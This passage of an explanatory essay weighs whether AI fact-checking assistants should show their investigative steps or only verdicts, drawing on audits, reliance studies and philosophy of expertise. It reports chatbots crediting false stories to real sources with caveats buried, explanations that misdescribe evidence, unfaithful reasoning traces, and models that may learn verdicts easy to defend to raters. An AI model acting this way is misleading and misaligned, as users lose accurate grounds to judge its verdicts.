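# Should AI verification assistants show their investigative steps or only give verdicts?

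## What an AI verification assistant does and what it can show

An AI verification assistant takes a claim, looks for evidence about it and reports whether it is true. Chatbots with web search, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok on the social network X, do this when a user asks them to check something. Some research groups have also built systems that only check claims. The assistant's conclusion, such as "true" or "false", is its verdict. Its investigative steps are what it did to reach that verdict, including splitting up the claim, searching, choosing evidence and reasoning. A designer can display the verdict alone or add some or all of the steps. It is an open question whether seeing the steps too helps people judge claims and decide how far to trust the assistant.

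Roughly 24% of US adults use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone, according to Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections*. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots at all that winter, so if the two surveys are comparable, close to half of chatbot users check claims this way. On X, users make these requests publicly by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?", and the bot answers underneath. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median delay of 59 seconds in a sample from January and February 2026. In 2025, such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and a second bot on X, Perplexity, according to *@Grok Is This True?*.

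The answers are right more often than not. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, to test six popular chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The marking was strict: an answer that reached the right conclusion after a misleading opening counted as a failure. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. In a separate NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report a similar result for ten Western chatbots, which failed to debunk pro-China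 falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, largely because they often declined to answer.

Both tests used only false claims, but people ask about true ones just as often. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. An assistant that called everything false would do very well on NewsGuard's questions but fail about half of the people who asked Grok about those posts. Some apparent error is also disagreement over the right verdict. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%.

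Users of assistants at this level must decide which verdicts to believe. They can err by accepting a wrong verdict (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). If they do no further research, they have little to judge by except what the assistant shows them.

### From claim to verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one assistant works. The team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old, on demonstrations written by human raters. The assistant checks one sentence at a time.

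The system first splits the sentence into separate factual claims. For example, a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C becomes the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs in a day. The system then runs a series of web searches for material that supports or contradicts each claim. Each search returns about five results, with a short snippet from each page, and the system selects and numbers the most relevant quotations from these snippets. It then writes a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations by number, and rates the claim. Finally, it gives an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is accurate.

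A separate program discards any output whose quotations do not match the snippets word for word, or whose explanation of a claim cites nothing. The quotations are therefore genuine, but they may be irrelevant or come from a bad page, as Jain and colleagues warned their participants.

To calculate its confidence, the assistant checks the same sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of the outputs pass the format check. The majority among these decides the verdict, and the size of the majority is the confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 outputs rate the sentence accurate, the confidence is 91%. In practice the assistant only answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", so its confidence could not fall below 50%. Its verdicts were less reliable when its confidence was low. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

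The user sees one of those outputs. A second model, which the team trained on human preferences between outputs, scores all the outputs that agree with the majority, and the assistant displays the one with the highest score. The displayed steps, however detailed, therefore come from a single run out of dozens, selected partly for its appeal to human raters, and the user does not see any runs that ended in the opposite verdict.

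### Levels of disclosure

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026; a different Warren) reports an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking. The experiment used the claim that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without ever generating as much energy as went into building it. The assistant, which ran on a mid-sized open language model, had two passages of evidence and returned the correct verdict, "false". The table shows what a user would see at each level of disclosure.

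| What the assistant shows | The windmill claim at that level |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | False. |
| Verdict with confidence | False, 31% certainty. |
| Source links | False, with the titles and addresses of two web pages. |
| Quoted evidence | One passage from a fact-check of an internet meme. The meme trimmed a professor's words; the full text explains that a badly placed windmill may never repay its energy, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A second passage, which finds that making a turbine does not take more energy than the turbine produces in its working life. |
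| Explanation | The assistant's own account: the claim rests on a misrepresented quotation, well-sited windmills repay their energy quickly, and the second passage confirms it. |
| Reasoning trace, or a summary of it | The text the model produced before answering: perhaps a first guess, a comparison of the meme with the original, some hesitation over the word "could". |
| Case for and against | For: a badly placed windmill may never repay its energy. Against: a well-placed one does so within a few years, and turbines in general produce more than they cost. |

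The entries for links, trace and two-sided case are illustrations, because Warren and colleagues deliberately withheld the names of the sources and their assistant produced neither a trace nor a debate.

A user who sees only a verdict can accept it, reject it or start the search over. Adding a number helps only if the user knows what it means, as the windmill case shows. Warren and colleagues derived their certainty score from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model divides its probability between "true" and "false". A low score on such a scale means the split is nearly even, though the model can still lean towards "false". Someone who reads "False, 31%" as a 31% chance of being right would conclude that the claim is probably true. A score of 31% could not occur on the scale that Jain and colleagues used.

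Links show users where the assistant looked and let them read the pages themselves. But a linked page may not support the sentence beside the link. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited sources.

Quoted evidence shows the user the exact wording, which matters here because the claim contains the word "could" and, according to the first passage, a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as it took to build. Taken literally, the claim is true of some windmills. The verdict "false" fits it as a statement about windmills in general, which is how the meme used it. A user who reads the passage can notice this difference and decide which reading they care about, but a user who sees only the verdict can't.

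An explanation is text that the assistant writes to justify its verdict, so it can misdescribe the evidence. In the windmill experiment, a second kind of explanation listed what had raised or lowered the assistant's certainty. There the assistant counted the words "never generate" in a fact-check's headline as agreeing with the claim, although the headline quoted those words to deny them. The verdict was correct, but a careful reader would catch this mistake and might reject the verdict because of it.

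A model produces a reasoning trace while working toward its answer, and an explanation afterward. The trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not show what produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided. Explanations may be unfaithful too.

For the two-sided display, Jain and colleagues showed users the highest-scoring output supporting "accurate" and the highest-scoring one supporting "inaccurate". The drawback is that this gave participants twice as much text as the next longest display.

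A display can include one of these levels without the ones before it. In one of the nine displays Jain and colleagues tested, participants saw the search results and selected quotations but no verdict, explanation or confidence level. A user checking the windmill claim would get the two passages and have to reach a conclusion unaided. A designer can also show an explanation without the quotations, or only a verdict and a number. The choice between showing the steps and giving only the verdict therefore leaves out an important option, which is to show what the assistant found without its conclusion.

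### What current products display

On X, most of Grok's verdicts come with evidence that users cannot trace. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify Grok's answers by their sourcing and found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without citing any evidence. These were short public replies, so the percentages may differ for Grok's longer answers elsewhere.

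Other products show more. Gemini's "double-check" feature and Consensus, a chatbot for questions that call for research, present evidence in the same window as the answer, as Warren and colleagues note. The AI summaries in Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo cite web pages, and their makers treat these links as part of the safeguard. Microsoft told NPR that it encourages users "to review sources for accuracy", and Google defended some of the answers that NPR had marked as failures by saying they offered useful context and links. Both replies leave some of the checking to the user.

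Some answers comment on their sources. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Such caveats are easier to miss when they appear late in an answer. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; a network of pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so a user who read just the opening would have seen a false claim credited to a respectable source.

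Another claim that Warren and colleagues used, that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, shows why people disagree about whether assistants should show their investigative steps. Their assistant judged the claim true with 73% certainty. The verdict was wrong, and one of the two passages the assistant relied on contained the words "but not all tea bags".

One argument for showing the steps is that the user can read that passage and overrule the assistant immediately. If the assistant showed only "true, 73%", the user would have to repeat the search to find the mistake. An assistant that reasons badly may still have gathered useful evidence.

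Sceptics would point out that the assistant wrote an explanation for this verdict too, and that it supported "true". The explanations in the experiment always supported whatever verdict the assistant had reached. If people find such explanations convincing whether or not the verdict is right, showing the explanations will raise trust without helping people tell good verdicts from bad.

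## Calibration, reliance and how they are measured

Experiments can test whether explanations help people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones or only raise trust. The result depends on what the researcher measures, because an explanation can raise users' scores while making them worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an assistant will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting its verdicts. People sometimes rely on advisers they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who trusts an assistant in general may also reject a particular verdict.

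Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", but the answers predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but their self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations changed how often people took correct advice, while the average trust rating hardly moved (4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, on a seven-point scale). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. A finding that users trust an assistant more when it shows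 its steps therefore does not establish whether the steps help them rely on it in the right cases.

Overreliance and underreliance are both errors of behaviour, and how much of each a study finds depends on how it counts them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, compare totals, so that users over-rely if they accept more verdicts than the assistant gets right. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 claims, and a user accepts 60 of the right verdicts and all 20 wrong ones. The user has accepted 80 verdicts, which matches the number the assistant got right, so comparing totals finds no overreliance. Counting case by case finds 20 instances of overreliance, where the user accepted a wrong verdict, and 20 of underreliance, where the user rejected a right one.

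### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant gives ten verdicts, seven of them right, and two users, Ana and Ben, estimate how likely each verdict is to be right. Ana says 70% every time. She is well calibrated because her confidence matches the assistant's record, but her estimates don't distinguish the right verdicts from the wrong ones. Ben says 95% for each right verdict and 75% for each wrong one. He is overconfident, since his estimates average 89%, but he discriminates perfectly because he is surer of every right verdict than of any wrong one. If he had time to check only three verdicts, he would pick the three that are wrong.

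*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used four measures of confidence, which the table applies to Ana and Ben. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bias | Mean confidence minus accuracy (the share that were right) | 0 | +0.19 |
| Confidence gap | Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0 | 0.20 |
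| Area under the confidence curve | Chance that a random right case got higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | Mean of (confidence − outcome)² | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A positive calibration bias means overconfidence. A bias of zero can still hide large errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence may cancel out. For example, someone who is 90% sure of five wrong verdicts and 10% sure of five right ones has a bias of zero.

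The area under the confidence curve measures discrimination. To draw the curve, a researcher lowers a cut-off from full confidence to none and plots the share of right cases that fall above it against the share of wrong cases that do. An area of 0.5 means discrimination is at chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect. The measure uses only the order of the ratings, so Ben's overconfidence does not lower his score.

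The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. A person who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Fernandes and colleagues applied these measures to participants' confidence in their answers to logic problems they solved with an AI's help. Participants who saw only the AI's answers had a calibration bias of +0.19, an area of 0.59 and a Brier score of 0.29. They were overconfident and barely better than chance at knowing when they were right. Their Brier score would have been better if they had reported 50% confidence in every answer.

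Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that people's general response tendencies distort simple correlations between confidence and accuracy. The area under the curve isn't affected by whether average confidence is high or low, but according to *The future of metacognition research* it still changes with task performance. A display that makes a task easier can therefore change the area even if users have not become better at judging their own answers.

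### Measures of reliance

Other measures look at which verdicts people accept. The false-trust rate, from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong:

false-trust rate = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all verdicts accepted

A user can keep this rate low by accepting almost no verdicts, so studies also need to report the share of correct verdicts that the user accepts.

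A more basic difficulty is that acceptance may not show any influence. If a user already believes a false claim and the assistant wrongly calls it true, the user will accept the verdict, but the assistant has changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking participants for an answer before showing the AI's advice and then letting them revise it. They leave out the cases where the advice matches the first answer and calculate two rates from the rest:

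relative AI reliance = times the user switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ times the user began wrong and got right advice

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the user began right and got wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1. A low first rate means underreliance, and a low second rate means overreliance.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. With the highlighting, relative AI reliance was 39% rather than 30%, and relative self-reliance was 69% rather than 72%. The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance and that people were not simply accepting more advice, whether right or wrong. The evidence for this is thin, because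 the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data are compatible with a fall in relative self-reliance of up to about 10 points.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher rate of AI reliance than explanations that only listed influential features, and to a lower rate of self-reliance than no explanation. An overall accuracy score would have combined these two effects.

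The drawback of this method is that it changes the situation, since people rarely write down their own answer before asking a chatbot. Schoeffer and colleagues also note that a first answer may anchor the second. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer first, so most of this evidence comes from people who had already committed to an answer.

### Why the error rate matters

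In an invented example of how accuracy can rise while discrimination falls, an assistant checks 100 true-or-false claims and gets 80 right. Users who reject a verdict take the opposite answer, so they are right whenever they reject a wrong verdict.

With verdicts alone, users accept 70% of the correct verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. They get 56 claims right by accepting the verdict and 12 by rejecting it, a total of 68. With explanations, they accept 85% of the correct verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. They then get 68 claims right by accepting and 6 by rejecting, a total of 74.

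With explanations, the gap between the two acceptance rates has halved, from 30 percentage points to 15, and the false-trust rate has risen from 12.5% to 17%. The signal detection measure d′, which measures discrimination while allowing for a general shift towards accepting, has also fallen, from 0.78 to 0.51. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss these changes and recommend the explanations.

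Scores went up because users accepted more verdicts of both kinds, and most verdicts were right. Schoeffer and colleagues give the formula for people who cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones at all. If they accept a share *A* of verdicts from an assistant with accuracy *p*, their expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

which rises with *A* whenever the assistant is right more than half the time. The users who saw explanations accepted 82 verdicts in all. Someone who accepted 82 at random would expect to get 69 claims right, one more than the users who saw only verdicts and had some ability to tell them apart.

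If the assistant is less accurate, the ranking reverses. Let *a* be the share of right verdicts that users accept and *b* the share of wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

and the table gives the result for several values of *p*, with the acceptance rates held fixed.

| Assistant's accuracy | Verdicts alone | With explanations | Accepting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
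| 50% | 65% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 95% | 69.5% | 82.3% | 95% |

Explanations raise acceptance of right verdicts by 15 points and of wrong verdicts by 30 points. These effects balance when the assistant is right two thirds of the time, because right verdicts are then twice as common as wrong ones. If the assistant is less accurate than that, explanations do net harm.

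Users in both groups are twice as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one (60% against 30%, and 30% against 15%), so the accuracy at which accepting every verdict would work as well as their own judgment is the same for both groups. At 80% accuracy, users would have to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one for their rejections to do more good than harm, and at 95%, more than 19 times as likely.

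Real experiments can show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people relied on AI advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did not affect acceptance of right and wrong advice detectably differently, so the increase in appropriate reliance is not evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

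Experimenters often set the AI's accuracy at 50%. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, and Fernandes and colleagues used an AI that was right on five of ten problems. The classifier that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. A participant who always followed its advice would have scored 50% in the experiment but about 86% on ordinary reviews.

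Showing participants many AI mistakes is an efficient way to study discrimination. As Palod and colleagues point out, if the AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything do well and every display looks good. A participant who judged 20 verdicts from a 95% accurate assistant would see about one mistake, too few to measure discrimination. But results from these studies poorly predict how accurate users will be in practice, because frequent mistakes make any increase in acceptance look worse than it would with a better assistant.

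If researchers report acceptance of right and wrong verdicts separately, a reader can correct for this by putting both rates into the formula with a realistic value of *p*. The correction assumes that people behave the same way when mistakes are rare, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly accurate AI and too little on less accurate AI. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who searched images for a target missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one study where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half. That task involved no AI advice, but if users look for an assistant's mistakes in the same way, then as assistants improve and mistakes become rarer, users will catch a smaller share of them than laboratory results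 suggest.

More accurate assistants also change which user errors matter most. If an assistant is 95% accurate on 1,000 claims and users accept its verdicts at the rates for explanations in the example, they would accept 35 of the 50 wrong verdicts and reject about 143 of the 950 right ones. Most of their errors would come from underreliance, and judged on accuracy alone, the best display would be the one that persuaded them to accept every verdict. That standard makes sense if all errors are equally harmful, but less so if believing a false verdict about a medicine is worse than doubting a true one, or if the user is there to catch the assistant's remaining mistakes.

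An assistant with high average accuracy can still do badly on some groups of claims, such as the low-confidence sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues. At the acceptance rates in the example, explanations would raise users' accuracy from 69% to 78% across all the study's sentences but lower it from 66% to 63% on the low-confidence ones. A display that raises acceptance of right verdicts without raising acceptance of wrong ones would improve accuracy in both cases.

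### Complementarity

In the example, users with explanations get 74 claims right, fewer than the 80 that the assistant gets right alone. A person and an AI show complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone:

accuracy together > the higher of (person's accuracy, AI's accuracy)

Whether a person with AI outperforms the better of the two working alone is a much harder test than whether AI helps the person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

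The combination of people and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that gave people the same kind of AI help, at 73% accuracy, on different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

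In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected performance, and they suggest that researchers give both less attention. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also concludes that explanations rarely lead to complementarity, although some experiments have achieved it. But the meta-analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways, and it measured performance rather than discrimination. If explanations mostly make people more likely to accept the AI's answers, they will raise performance where the AI is accurate and lower it where it is not, so the average effect may be near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect how such factors interact.

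Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

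In this comparison, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This fits the worked example, where explanations lift users from 68 to 74, still below the assistant's 80. The association does not show that explanations improve discrimination, or even that they caused the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

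These results predict losses when people and AI check claims together. Checking is a decision task rather than a creative one, and in the 2024 meta-analysis combinations fell short on decisions (g = −0.27). The AI may also be better at checking than most users. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people working without the assistant averaged 75.1%, against its 87.7%. The 2026 synthesis suggests a way to avoid such losses, since combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% by keeping the assistant's verdict where its confidence was high and giving people only the remaining sentences, along with the evidence it had found.

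## Trusting a verdict and judging an argument

People can learn from an expert by taking the expert's word or by judging the expert's reasons for themselves. If an assistant gives only a verdict, users can learn from it only in the first way. If it also shows its steps, they can try to judge its reasons, though philosophers disagree about how often laypeople can do that.

Understanding the reasons for a verdict also helps people answer later objections. If a friend quotes the professor to defend the windmill claim, someone who has read the evidence can explain that the meme trimmed the quote, while someone who has only heard that the claim is false will have no reply. *Inquiring for yourself for others* (Winokur, 2025) explains that the philosopher Jonathan Matheson counts this ability among the benefits of thinking a question through. The benefit remains even if asking an expert would have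 been more likely to produce the right answer.

People can also repeat an argument without following it. UNC's *Playing the Expert* (2023), an essay on laypeople who do their own research, calls this "epistemic cosplay". A user who pastes an assistant's explanation into an online debate may be doing the same.

### Relying on reasons one does not have

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defended taking an expert's word. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a layperson that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer. The layperson has not read the studies and perhaps could not assess them, but has good reason to believe that the researcher has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig considered this enough to make the layperson's belief rational. The layperson's reasons concern the researcher, who has done the necessary inquiry, and add nothing to the evidence about laetrile. If the researcher relied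 on someone else, the chain must end with a person who has the evidence.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that being rational sometimes means declining to think for oneself. Laypeople may raise objections, but they should let the expert decide whether an objection is any good. Hardwig's one exception is that laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues.

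A verification assistant is usually part of a chain of sources, because it relies on web pages that may rely on other sources. Users need some reason to think that it searched competently and that the chain ends in real evidence. Unlike a bare verdict, source links show part of the chain, which can help even users who could not follow the arguments on the linked pages.

### What a novice can go on

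Hardwig called the layperson's trust "blind". In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought this too pessimistic and asked how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. The table lists Goldman's five kinds of evidence for making this choice, each with a counterpart for an AI assistant.

| Goldman's evidence | Counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' | Its explanation, reasoning trace, or case for and against |
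| Agreement from other experts | Other assistants, fact-checkers or sources that reach the same conclusion |
| Appraisals by people able to judge experts, including credentials | Audits such as NewsGuard's |
| Interests and biases | Who built the assistant, and who published the pages it used |
| Track record | How often its past verdicts were right |

Arguments can persuade a novice in two ways. In what Goldman calls direct justification, the novice has good grounds to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. This is hard because many of an expert's premises are "esoteric", meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. Indirect justification comes from noticing how well someone argues. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, a novice who can't evaluate the answers may still infer that the first expert knows more and is probably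 right. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

These signs work badly for judging an assistant. An explanation written to support one verdict isn't challenged, so users can't see how well it would hold up against objections. Language models also write fluently whether their verdicts are right or wrong. Showing both sides gives users an opposing argument, but if the same model writes both, one side may look weak only because the model didn't find stronger support for it.

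Agreement is also easy to overrate. Suppose sources X and Y both assert a claim, H. Goldman's analysis weighs their joint testimony by multiplying two ratios:

*L*₁ = P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)

*L*₂ = P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to repeat X when H is false as when it is true, *L*₂ is 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose two news sites would each report a claim with 80% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false. One report raises a reader's probability from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent report raises it to 94%. If the second site copies the first, the probability stays at 80%, however many more sites copy it. An assistant that reports only "five sources agree" doesn't tell the user whether they agree independently, which is what the user most needs to know.

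The same question arises about the repeated runs behind the confidence score in Jain and colleagues' study. The runs use the same model and so share its blind spots, but they are not copies of one another, since how much they agreed helped predict whether the verdict was right.

Interests are often easier for a novice to assess. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who sponsored a report can use that information without knowing any oncology.

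### The argument for showing the steps

The argument for disclosure has three premises:

1. Users can judge whether the steps support the verdict.
2. Judging the steps is easier than checking the claim afresh.
3. Users will do it.

If all three are true, showing the steps should improve users' judgement.

Whether users can judge the steps depends on what the steps contain. In the tea-bag case, anyone who read the quoted evidence could see that it conflicted with the verdict. But few readers could tell whether a statistical analysis supports its conclusion. Levy (2022) says in *Do your own research!* that even expertise in a neighbouring field may not help. For example, a specialist in cognitive neuroscience may be unable to assess a claim about developmental neuroscience.

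Winokur is more hopeful about general skills that carry over from one subject to another, such as asking whether there is any evidence for a statement and how it compares with the evidence against. But Winokur notes that people tend to stop inquiring once a matter feels clear, and that a manipulator can produce this feeling with a bad theory. A tidy explanation for a wrong verdict could have the same effect.

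Finding a flaw in the steps is also less informative than it seems. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a reader finds a flaw in the steps behind 10% of its right verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones. The chance that a verdict is right rises only to 82% when the reader finds no flaw and falls to 67% when the reader finds one, so rejecting a verdict because of a flaw would usually be a mistake. Rejecting the windmill verdict because of the misread headline would have been such a mistake. Now suppose the reader looks only for quotations that flatly contradict the verdict, and finds them behind 2% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones. A verdict contradicted in this way has only a 21% chance of being right, so rejecting it makes sense. These invented figures show why it matters which flaws a display lets people find.

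Judging the steps is easier than doing the investigation when the evidence is on the screen, because a user can read two quoted passages much faster than find them. But Goldman points out that novices often don't know what evidence might defeat an expert's argument, and neither an explanation nor a list of sources will reveal a page that the assistant missed. To discover the omission, the user would have to redo the search that the assistant was meant to save them.

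The same wish to save work makes it doubtful that users will check. Nguyen observes in *Transparency is Surveillance* that people who oversee experts often lack time as well as expertise. A scientist who becomes a chief executive may be able to evaluate the company's research but not have the time. Opening more processes to inspection also leaves less attention for each one. Experiments have measured how often users look at source links and quotations.

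Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. Levy (2025) writes in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that people assess, among other things, whether a speaker is likely to be competent, whether the speaker has an interest in misleading them, and how plausible the message is. Users who see only a verdict can consider its plausibility and whatever they know about the assistant. If the assistant also names its sources, users can judge whether the people behind the evidence are likely to be competent and whether they have an interest in misleading others.

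Users take a risk when they judge an assistant's steps only by whether they seem plausible. They may examine the steps closely when a verdict surprises them but accept them with little scrutiny when it confirms what they already thought. Mercier, in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, argues that biases make solitary reasoning hazardous but do less harm when people argue with one another. A user who reads an assistant's steps alone has nobody to challenge their biases in this way.

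### How an audience changes the steps

The argument for disclosure also assumes that the steps would be the same if nobody saw them. Sperber (2013) gives a reason to think they would be worse. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, he argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners might catch them if they didn't. He was replying to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who attributed reliable communication mostly to speakers' honesty and little to hearers' vigilance.

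If Sperber is right, showing the steps could protect even users who never read them. On X, where Grok answers in public, one person who opens a link and finds it doesn't support the verdict can warn other users. The risk of being caught creates pressure to be accurate only if someone suffers consequences, and here that would have to be the company behind the assistant.

In *Trust and Transparency*, one of the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill argued that transparency can also create more ways to deceive the public. People who know that others will read everything they write may be less truthful or make only bland statements. O'Neill held that people deciding whom to trust need both information and the means to judge it. Nguyen makes a similar point about an economist who posts raw spreadsheets publicly, since only another economist can use them.

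Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimated the harm. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons. A paediatrician, for instance, may see at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to explain how they can tell. Experts are therefore under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow, which distorts what they do as well as what they say.

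Nguyen distinguishes three degrees of distortion, which the US National Endowment for the Arts can illustrate. Members of Congress criticised the agency because plays it funded did badly at the box office. Under *deception*, its experts would choose plays on artistic merit and invent another reason to give the public. Under *limitation*, they would consider only plays likely to sell a decent number of tickets, then choose among those on merit. Under *guidance*, they would choose the plays likely to sell the most tickets.

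Training can put a similar pressure on an assistant. The format check in Jain and colleagues' system resembles limitation, because the assistant can't return a verdict without a quotation to cite. If developers reward a model for steps that human raters like, it could learn to give verdicts that are easy to defend, which would be closer to guidance. But showing users steps that the assistant would have produced anyway doesn't put this pressure on it unless their reactions feed back into its design or training.

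Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can manipulate people. Klenk explains this with an "indifference view", under which influence is manipulative when the influencer does not care whether it reveals good reasons to the person influenced. A developer who shows users whichever explanation they find most convincing, without asking whether it helps them judge the verdict, would fit that description.

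Nguyen does not conclude that experts should keep their reasons secret, because secrecy also hides bias and corruption. Nguyen argues that oversight is most justified when the people overseen are likely to be biased and the overseers are careful, and most harmful when skilled people answer to inattentive or inexpert overseers. By that standard, the case for asking users to inspect an assistant's reasoning weakens as the assistant improves.

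### The argument for giving only the verdict

The opposing argument also has three premises:

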